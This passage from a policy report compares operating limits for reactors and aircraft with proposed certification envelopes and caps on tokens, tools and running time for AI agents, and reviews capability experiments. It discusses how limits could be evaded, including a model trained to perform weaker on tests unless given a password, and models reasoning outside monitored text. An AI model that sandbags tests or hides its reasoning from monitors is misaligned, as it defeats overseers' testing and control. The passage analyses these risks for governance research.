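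A plant that repairs a failed pump within its completion time, such as the 72 hours allowed for an emergency cooling train, does not have to report the failure on this ground. It must report if the repair takes longer and the plant keeps running, or if staff discover that the pump had been out of order for weeks.

That last case makes the number of reports hard to interpret. When a pump fails a routine test, NRC guidance normally lets the company assume that it failed at that moment, unless firm evidence shows that it failed earlier. Suppose a company tests a standby pump every 92 days and the pump is equally likely to fail on any of them. The chance that it failed within the three days before the test is 3 ÷ 92, or about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, the plant unknowingly exceeded its 72-hour limit, and most of those cases would never appear in the count. The true share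 is below 97 per cent because some pumps fail from the strain of starting, but many breaches are probably missing from the records.

US plants filed more than 2,000 event reports a year in the mid-1980s and a few hundred a year by the 2010s, from roughly 100 reactors in both periods. Plants became more reliable over those decades, with fewer unplanned shutdowns, but the NRC also narrowed the reporting rules, most recently in 2001. The totals include every kind of reportable event, of which operation prohibited by the specifications is only one, so they don't measure how much compliance with operating limits improved.

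### Permission to stay outside a limit

Sometimes obeying a specification would be riskier than briefly breaking it. A repair may need another six hours when only two remain in the completion time, and a shutdown strains equipment and operators. A hurricane or heatwave may also leave the grid short of power. The company can then ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a fixed period.

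The company usually makes its case in a telephone conference and must follow up in writing within days. It has to explain what went wrong, why it could not have applied for a licence amendment in time, and what it will do to limit the risk in the meantime. NRC guidance has used a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the added probability of core damage. This is a twentieth of the cap that applies when plants calculate completion times from a risk model. If a broken component raises the core-damage frequency by 10⁻⁴ per year, an extension reaches the threshold after 1.8 days.

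The NRC may grant a notice and still penalise whatever mistake, such as poor maintenance, put the plant in that position. In recent years it has usually granted no more than a handful of notices across the whole fleet. This suggests that the standard limits rarely force a pointless shutdown, but companies may also ask only when they expect to succeed. The count also excludes plants that shut down without asking.

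### FAA penalties

The FAA's enforcement cases show that a penalty need not be proportional to the number of flights. In 2010 the agency proposed to fine American Airlines $625,000 over an MD-80 with a faulty air data computer, which processes speed and altitude readings. The FAA said mechanics had deferred the repair under the airline's minimum equipment list, although the list did not allow that computer to be out of order. The aircraft then made ten passenger flights, according to the agency, which puts the proposed fine at $62,500 per flight.

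In January 2020 the FAA proposed a $3.92 million penalty against Southwest Airlines, alleging that in 2018 the airline had made 21,505 flights with 44 aircraft whose recorded weight or balance data were wrong. The proposed penalty was about $182 per flight. With wrong data, a crew cannot be sure that its aircraft is within the weight limit, although it may be. The American crews also had wrong information about their aircraft, whose records led them to believe that both air data computers worked.

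Both sums are proposals, and airlines often settle for less. Penalties also do not measure how often breaches occur. Under a voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that promptly reports its own violation and fixes the cause can usually avoid a fine. Since 2015 the agency has also preferred retraining and improved procedures to legal action when a violation was unintentional and the offender cooperates. A fall in penalties could therefore reflect better compliance, more disclosure or a more lenient policy.

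A violation rate needs a denominator. For minimum equipment lists, the natural denominator is the number of flights that depart with a deferred fault, and for weight limits it is the number of takeoffs close to the limit. The FAA publishes neither number. Airlines hold much of this information in their maintenance and flight data systems and share some of it with the FAA on condition that it stays confidential.

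### Why the accidents prevented cannot be counted

Investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how many accidents a limit prevents. Researchers would have to compare similar machines with and without the limit, but regulators impose limits on whole fleets at once, usually along with new equipment and training. After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities raised the reactivity margin and redesigned the control rods in the same programme, so the absence of a second such accident does not show which change mattered more.

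Even a clean comparison would take too long for the worst accidents. If 95 reactors each have a core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the fleet would average one such accident about every 530 years. If removing a limit doubled the frequency, the interval would shrink to about 260 years, and several decades without an accident would be unsurprising in either case. Engineers therefore have to estimate the value of a limit with the same kind of risk model that sets some completion times.

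## Proposals to attach operating conditions to AI approvals

Researchers have proposed several ways to attach operating limits to AI systems, most of them modelled on aircraft certification or driverless cars. The proposals are fairly specific about what to limit but much vaguer about how to set the numerical limits.

### A deployment card with the force of law

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the approval closest to an aircraft type certificate. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee every model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer would need the agency's permission to begin training. During training, the two would agree on a certification basis (a list of requirements for that particular model) and on the tests to show compliance with each requirement. The FAA also tailors requirements to aircraft with unusual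 features. For the Airbus A380, it added 32 special conditions to its standard rules.

If the model passed, the agency would issue a model deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy it. Deploying it under any other conditions would be illegal. The card could also require outside monitoring, human oversight, emergency shutdown procedures and secure data centres. The agency could inspect the developer, fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

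The operating conditions would depend partly on test results. A developer whose model failed a requirement could change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or narrow the planned deployment so that the requirement no longer applied. For example, a model that showed too much bias for public release might still qualify for use by the developer's trusted staff. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar choice when they seek approval for flight in icing conditions.

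Testers would try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using the methods available in the planned deployment. They would not have to retrain the model if customers couldn't. Under the reactor rules' Criterion 2, the ban on retraining would become an operating limit. This reasoning works well for conditions such as who may use a model and through what interface. It is harder to see how a failed test would lead to a numerical limit, such as a maximum of two hours between human checks.

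### Operating domains borrowed from driverless cars

A driverless car's operational design domain might be limited to motorways in clear weather, excluding city streets and snow. Engineers can then concentrate on the hazards within that domain, and the car should not drive itself outside it.

Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories suited to AI: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of patients with darker skin. The application is health, the hazard arises from the training data, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Assessors rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, propose mitigations, and repeat the rating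 until no unacceptable risk remains.

She argues that this makes risk assessment manageable, because a general model has so many uses that nobody could list all its hazards. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and her sample list has 17 areas of application, from journalism to defence.

She does not include running time among her categories and lists computing power and tools only as assets to protect, though she invites others to add categories. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an operating limit for agents. Its autonomy envelope specifies the agent's level of autonomy, the actions it may take, the tools it may use, and how far it may proceed before a checkpoint. The envelope changes with the conditions, as a takeoff weight limit does.

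Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. A clinical procedure is under way in one room, so the software blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to another room is poorly lit but still within the certified domain, so the robot may use it if it stays below a set speed. Outside the certified domain, none of the later safety guarantees hold, and the system must restrict the plan or hand control to a person.

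### Certificates for levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They define five levels by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
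| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

A government agency, non-profit organisation or company would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a given level. The certifier would then run its own tests.

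The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a tool for editing databases, for instance, although a minor change might get a faster review. This is stricter than section 50.59, which lets a reactor operator make many changes without asking the regulator.

The certificate would not show that the agent is safe. Feng and colleagues concede that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. Users may also approve requests without reading them. The level also doesn't limit how long an agent runs, so a level 4 agent that met no obstacles and took no consequential action could run for days without contacting anyone.

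The proposed test can also understate the autonomy of an agent that performs badly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and testers then increase the help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that acts without supervision but is bad at the tasks could fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though it doesn't stop to ask permission.

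### Envelopes with a pass mark

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give the most formal definition of a design envelope for an agent. It has five parts: the actions the agent may take (Π), the subjects it may deal with (Σ), the safety properties that must always hold (Φ), the legal rules that apply (Γ) and its level of autonomy (Λ). A run complies with the envelope only if every step meets all of these conditions:

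- the action is in Π
- the subject matter is within Σ
- every property in Φ holds
- the action satisfies every rule in Γ

One of their examples is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file a report with the authorities or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. One of its safety properties is never telling a customer that it has reported them. If the agent were also allowed to send routine emails, an email telling a customer about a report would still put the whole run outside the envelope, even if every other step was correct.

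The fifth part, autonomy, determines how much testing the agent needs. At level 0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at level 3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. This is sensible, but Tuan and Sanyal present it as an axiom and leave engineers to choose the figures. In their implementation, an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is approved, one that passes 80 to 95 per cent needs a human review, and one below 80 per cent is rejected. All failures count equally, so an agent that failed four scenarios in a hundred could be approved even if all four involved terrorist financing.

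The tests also fall short of the scheme's standard, which is that scenarios cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable legal requirements. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, the proposed method of generating scenarios covered 48 per cent on average, so a typical set of tests missed 13 of the 25 requirements on its checklist. The method did better than one based on imaginary users, which covered 33 per cent, but its lead over two simpler methods could have been due to chance. The researchers also planted faults in agents, though only 25, and the method's scenarios caught 40 per cent of them, the lowest rate of the four methods. The software that would stop an unapproved agent from going into service is still a proposal.

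Companies could also write their own envelopes. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose one that covers all three deployment settings, because it limits an agent's tools, the duration of its mandate and the resources it may use. In their fictional bank, an assistant may prepare a bill payment, but the customer must approve the exact payee, amount and date, and must approve again if any of these changes. The software also limits retries, steps and cost. The payment limits are those the bank already has, and reusing existing limits is a practical way to set a number where a comparable human activity has one. Cuneo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their framework improves real decisions.

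### The missing accident analysis

Reactor engineers can set operating limits by working backwards from an agreed list of accidents, using physics to predict how each one would unfold. General AI models have no such list and no equivalent of the physics.

*Certified Safe* counts listing the possible failures among the hardest problems. Aviation regulators have decades of accidents to draw on. They can foresee that both pilots might become incapacitated, so they require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. An AI regulator would have only a few years of experience, and might wrongly assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Several failures could also combine in a way that no single item on the list covers.

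An operational design domain shortens the list but does not supply the probabilities. Khlaaf explains that because hardware wears out or breaks at random, engineers can measure how often a valve or relay fails. Software fails because of design flaws, and does so every time the relevant conditions occur. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She therefore treats the probability of failure as an open problem, though her risk tables still require a likelihood rating.

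Bensalem and colleagues show what a calculation would need. They divide safety into three layers, which check the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, check the surroundings, and control the physical action. The overall probability is:

P(safe) = P(plan is acceptable) × P(surroundings are suitable, given an acceptable plan) × P(action is safe, given both)

If each factor were 99 per cent, the system would act safely on about 97 per cent of tasks. But no one can calculate these factors from the design of a language model. Estimating them from past runs is also difficult, because each step depends on the steps before it and the same instruction can lead to different plans. The estimates must be redone whenever the developer updates the model.

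The layers may also fail together if they all rely on the same language model. When each of the three layers fails on 1 per cent of tasks, the whole system fails on 1 per cent if the failures always coincide and on 3 per cent if they never do. A cautious regulator would assume 3 per cent and so might reject a system that is safe enough.

Ordinary testing can't easily fill the gap. Even if test runs were independent and typical of real use, a developer would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Each test set in the pilot by Tuan and Sanyal had 30 scenarios, and a perfect score on that many would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

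A cap on running time would be sensitive to this uncertainty. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm during each unsupervised run, and an agent is estimated to cause such harm once in 10,000 hours. The cap would be 10 hours. If the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, the right cap could be from 1 to 100 hours.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind them, including the assumption that the system in use is the same as the one tested. An agent that stores memories changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, and it may start helper agents that did not exist during the test. They conclude that test results do not justify broad claims about how agents will behave in service. Claims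 about a bounded mission could be justified once the methods for testing them mature, but the evidence would need an expiry date and someone would have to keep collecting it during use. The conclusion that bounded claims may be easier to justify supports Khlaaf's case for starting with a narrow domain.

A regulator might also manage without precise probabilities. The FAA can require a commercial space launch to have an expected number of casualties no higher than 0.0001, but Salvador thinks it unreasonable to expect that precision for AI. Regulators could instead rule out clearly unacceptable risks and reduce the rest as far as is reasonably practicable. Minimum equipment lists offer some support for this approach, since they rely on a few standard repair intervals, and regulators could sort AI deployments into similar categories. However, the aircraft these lists cover have already passed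 certification, and their parts have long service records, so a rough repair deadline is less risky than a rough limit on a new kind of agent.

### Applying aviation's rules to the documents

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that aviation's software rules do not work for AI systems but argues that they do work for the documents that govern those systems, such as a developer's standing instructions to a model or a company's policy for using an agent.

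The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must do this at every level of the design. A trained model has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements, and it may respond differently to the same input. But its instructions are a fixed text, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, state what the agent must not do, explain how someone will verify its work, and specify when they expire.

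Under DO-330, an aviation standard for the tools used in certification, a tool that changes must qualify again to the extent that the change affects its earlier approval. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman wants the same burden of proof for AI, and found that none of 34 governing documents for AI systems gave any condition for its own expiry. Zietsman also designed the method for scoring the documents, which weakens the paper's broader findings about their poor quality, but the finding about expiry is fairly easy to check.

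An approval can also lapse even if the software has not changed. Engineers can verify that the neural network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, matches a table of correct responses for every possible input. The table assumes that sensors are perfect and that other aircraft manoeuvre within certain limits. If those assumptions fail, the proof no longer shows that the aircraft is safe. An AI approval could likewise list its assumptions, such as which outside services the agent connects to, and expire when one of them stops being true.

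Zietsman concedes that even a complete document cannot control what an AI system does while it runs. It can only specify when people should stop and reassess. The proposal would also improve how limits are recorded more than how they are derived, because a complete document can still contain an arbitrary cap.

According to Zietsman, ED-324, an aviation standard for AI with a target date of December 2026, replaces complete software requirements with a complete operational design domain, and replaces exact behaviour with statistical bounds on performance.

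### Whether the danger lies in the model

All these schemes face the objection that a dangerous model is dangerous whatever its settings. Someone who stole it could run it without the approved conditions. New scaffolding can also make a model more capable after approval, which is why *Certified Safe* would require repeated tests for as long as the model is in use. That proposal covers only the model itself, not the products that other companies build with it. Richard and colleagues note that scaffolding may limit the effects of a model's weaknesses but does not remove the weaknesses.

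Operating conditions can reduce risk because a model needs access and time, as well as capability, to cause many kinds of harm. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, so testing the model alone cannot justify either deployment. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day without supervision and do little damage. Similarly, reactor fuel is dangerous whatever the control room settings are, but operating limits reduce the risk by protecting the barriers around it.

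The reply is convincing for harms that the agent would have to carry out itself, such as draining a bank account, but much weaker for harms that a single answer could enable. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, a chatbot with no tools could give a user the instructions in one message, and the user would supply the access and the time. Caps on tools or running time would do little to prevent that, so a regulator would still need to test what information the model can provide and whether it refuses.

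The reply also assumes that someone keeps control of the settings. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can remove a tool or stop a long task, but once it releases the model for download, users can choose their own scaffold and ignore the caps. Operating limits are therefore most useful for models that stay under their developer's control and whose main risk comes from their actions.

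### Which evasions would be hardest to stop

Salvador rates each of four ways of evading the proposed rules as "shallow" (solvable), "deep" (needing much more work) or "blurry" (possibly either).

| Evasion | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model in secret | Shallow | Few data centres can do it, and the cost is hard to hide |
| Faking test results | Blurry | Regulators could repeat a secret sample of the tests, but they understand AI tests less well than flight tests |
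| Dropping required safety measures | Blurry | Inspections might reveal it, but complicated safeguards are hard to check |
| Deploying a model without approval, or outside its approved conditions | Deep | A company could swap models or use one internally without outsiders noticing |

A developer could obtain approval for one model and then run another. It could also submit for testing a model trained to behave like a weaker one unless the user enters a password. Software in 11 million Volkswagen diesel vehicles similarly reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. Salvador therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers and using technical checks to confirm that the approved model is the one in use.

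Developers would have some reason to comply, because they release new models often and would need the regulator's approval for each. A company that lost the regulator's trust could fall behind while it waited for its next approval. This incentive would be weakest when a company thought its newest model was valuable enough to justify the risk, particularly if it could profit by using the model internally.

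The ratings are discouraging for caps on deployment settings. Training a very large model requires a huge data centre, which is hard to hide, but letting an approved agent run for three hours instead of two may mean changing one line in a settings file.

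## Experiments on how tools, running time and inference budget change capability

A regulator who cut an agent's permitted running time from three hours to two would need to know how much less the agent could then do. Aircraft engineers can answer the equivalent question about weight by calculating how steeply an aircraft climbs at each weight. For AI agents, the closest substitute is an experiment in which researchers keep the model fixed, change one setting and count the tasks the agent completes. Researchers have run many such experiments on the inference budget and several on tools, but apparently none on running time alone.

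### Inference budget

The most thorough study of the inference budget is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold. Each run had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. They recorded how many tokens a run had used when it first reached a correct answer, so they could work out the success rate at any smaller budget.

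| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

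The FrontierMath gain varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25 per cent. A software agent would therefore be held back noticeably by a cap of 1 million tokens but barely affected by one of 16 million. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

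Hacking tasks allow that kind of checking. When AISI gave ten models a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If an agent solves 30 per cent of tasks with 1 million tokens and 36 per cent with 2 million, it should solve about 42 per cent with 4 million. A regulator could use this pattern to predict how a tighter cap would affect the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for simulated attacks on whole networks, with gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off.

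These smooth curves are averages over many tasks or steps. On a single task, a cap can work more like a threshold. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not.

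Thresholds also appear at much smaller budgets. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 construction tasks, because it typically used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000 it completed 32 of 62. In a small control test, the researchers told the agent that its limit was 115,000 but enforced 230,000, and it succeeded on all four attempts, so only the enforced limit seemed to matter. Telling a model to use fewer tokens is therefore a poor substitute for a cap in the software.

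The effect of a larger inference budget also depends on the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped solving new hacking tasks after about 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving them after 800. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. A single cap would restrict some models far more than others, so regulators would probably have to set a separate cap for each model, as they set weight limits for each aircraft type.

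### Tool access

The clearest experiment on tools comes from mathematics. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, asked agents to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The agents could edit files, search a library of existing results, test short pieces of a proof and check the whole project. The researchers then removed tools from two models on a fixed set of 72 problems, with a budget of $200 per problem:

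| Tools removed | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| Library search | 35 | 44 |
| Checker for short pieces | 36 | 45 |
| Checker for the whole project | 24 | 39 |
| Both checkers | 1 | 4 |
| Everything except file tools | 1 | 1 |

Removing one checker does limited damage because the other can partly replace it, but agents with neither can solve almost nothing. A regulator who removed the tools one at a time would wrongly conclude that the checker for short pieces made no difference. Minimum equipment lists raise the same problem, since two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Ten tools allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test in full.

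Feedback mattered just as much in engineering. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on building simulations of machines such as tiltrotor aircraft. On ten tasks, the agent's average score fell from 78 to 8 when it kept most of its specialised tools but could no longer run the simulations it had built. It scored 18 when the researchers removed all the specialised tools but left it a simpler way to work. The researchers chose tasks that the agent already did well, which probably exaggerates the drop.

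Removing tools may not reduce an agent's capability if one of the remaining tools is powerful. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang (2026) limited two commercial coding agents to a single tool that runs code, and their success rates were statistically indistinguishable from those with the full set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 17.7 per cent of the questions about images in *AgentVista* (2026) with all its tools and 13.4 per cent with none. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), most models wrote worse chip-design code when they had to work through tools, possibly because they struggled to format and order their requests.

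These experiments measure how tools help an agent solve problems. Some tools also matter to a regulator because they let the agent do something harmful. An agent without a payment tool can't send payments, however capable it is, unless it can reach the bank another way, such as through a web browser. To limit tools like this, the regulator needs a complete list of what each tool can access more than it needs a capability curve.

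### Running time

Experiments that raise the time limit tend to raise other limits too. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares ways of giving models more computation, but its caps on tokens, model calls, tool calls and clock time all rise by the same multiple. The results therefore can't show the effect of extra time alone.

Running time probably affects capability mainly by limiting how many tokens and actions an agent can use. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the usual 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench allowed their agents about 7.3 million tokens, or 2.2 million an hour. That rate depends on the hardware running the model. For example, an agent that writes 50 tokens per second would produce 180,000 in an hour, and the same model on hardware ten times as fast would produce 1.8 million. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a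 computer's screen and keyboard, recalculated its results at a common rate of 100 tokens per second to separate the models' efficiency from their speed.

A cap on how long an AI system can work autonomously could still help with oversight, because it limits how long a mistake can continue before a person looks at the work. None of these experiments measures that benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the interval between human checks and count the errors people caught in time.

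### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI agents, the 50 per cent time horizon, is easy to confuse with running time because it is expressed in hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

METR pays people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form:

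P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

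METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working 20 times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in 81 minutes. A two-hour cap on its running time would sound strict but would allow 40 human-hours of work between checks.

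Estimates of the time horizon are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

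Researchers have measured how a token cap changes the horizon. For its hacking exercises, AISI uses a stricter version, the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For current frontier models, this horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times the budget gives 7 times the horizon. If the horizon follows a power law between those points, halving the budget shortens it by about 36 per cent. These measurements are the closest AI has to an aircraft's chart of weight against temperature, but they cover only one kind of task and one generation of models.

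### How a fixed cap ages

At METR's November rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year, which makes it about ten times as long after a year. If a regulator approved a cap based on tests of models with a 27-hour horizon, the best models a year later would have a horizon of about 270 hours and could do far more within the same settings.

A token cap slows this growth but does not stop it. In AISI's study of network attacks, which held the budget at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed out of 32 rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On the hacking exercises, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at a fixed 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at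 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

A regulator could try to compensate by lowering the cap. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens grows sixfold in a year, the relationship between budget and horizon implies that the cap would have to fall to roughly 165,000 tokens to bring the horizon back to two hours. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on tasks of about an hour, so a cap that low would also rule out much ordinary work. The calculation extrapolates well outside the range of budgets AISI tested, but it shows how quickly lowering the cap could become impractical.

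A time limit can also become too loose as models improve. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, each with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. An eight-hour limit chosen for the older model would therefore have given people using Fable 5 nearly twice the time they needed to reach the same result. The pilot covered a single task and counted the people's working time, not the agent's.

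Aviation mostly avoids this problem by tying each limit to a particular design, so an aircraft's maximum weight doesn't become more permissive when a competitor builds a better engine. An AI cap would also stay valid longer if it applied only to the tested combination of model and scaffold, as Feng and colleagues propose for their autonomy certificates. But the regulator would have to repeat the tests for every new model, and it couldn't easily plan for them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR's figure was still about tenfold.

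### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can cap the number of tokens they spend on this. The cap limits capability only if the model needs to write to reason. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers who improve pretraining may therefore make the cap less effective without intending to.

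For now, AI models can do only a little reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and if the trend continues, it will take more than four years to reach one hour. A strict cap on written reasoning would therefore still prevent an agent from solving most long problems, provided it can't write its reasoning somewhere else.

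An agent could write out its reasoning in a computer file or in comments on its code, so a cap on reasoning would have to count everything the model writes. The cap would then also limit the agent's actions, since the model requests each one in tokens. Tokens can be counted without reading the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but shows customers only a summary of the reasoning.

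In some designs, the number of tokens does not show how much computation a model has done. A looped language model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the number of loops from four to eight left the amount of written reasoning about the same on most tasks. The model did roughly twice as much computation for each token, but a token cap would not register the increase.

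### Limits for one agent and limits for a team

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent.

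Capping each agent would have done little to limit that total. With a cap of 1 million tokens each, 10,000 agents could still have used 10 billion tokens. If each agent could run for only eight hours, OpenAI could have replaced it ten times, passing its notes to the next agent each time. Reactor regulators face a smaller version of this problem, because the cap on added risk applies to each equipment outage separately, and the risks from several outages can add up.

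Splitting work among agents does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a success if any attempt was correct. Ten short attempts raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench and from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts. The comparison overstates the benefit of short attempts, because in practice someone has to recognise which of the ten answers is right.

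METR draws a similar distinction in defining a long task. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A per-agent cap restricts this kind of work more than it restricts separate problems, but agents can recover some of the lost continuity by passing notes to one another.

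Medium-length sessions can sometimes work better than very long or very short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents improve more slowly once they have filled their working memory a few times and had to summarise it. In a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. They beat the long session by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons. A per-agent cap could even improve a team's results if it led the operator to divide the work better.

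A regulator that wants to limit what a group of agents can achieve needs a cap on the whole job. Claude Code's spending cap covers a single session but not other sessions the same user starts, so the regulator's rule would also have to define which agents belong to one job.

### Why benchmark scores do not measure harm

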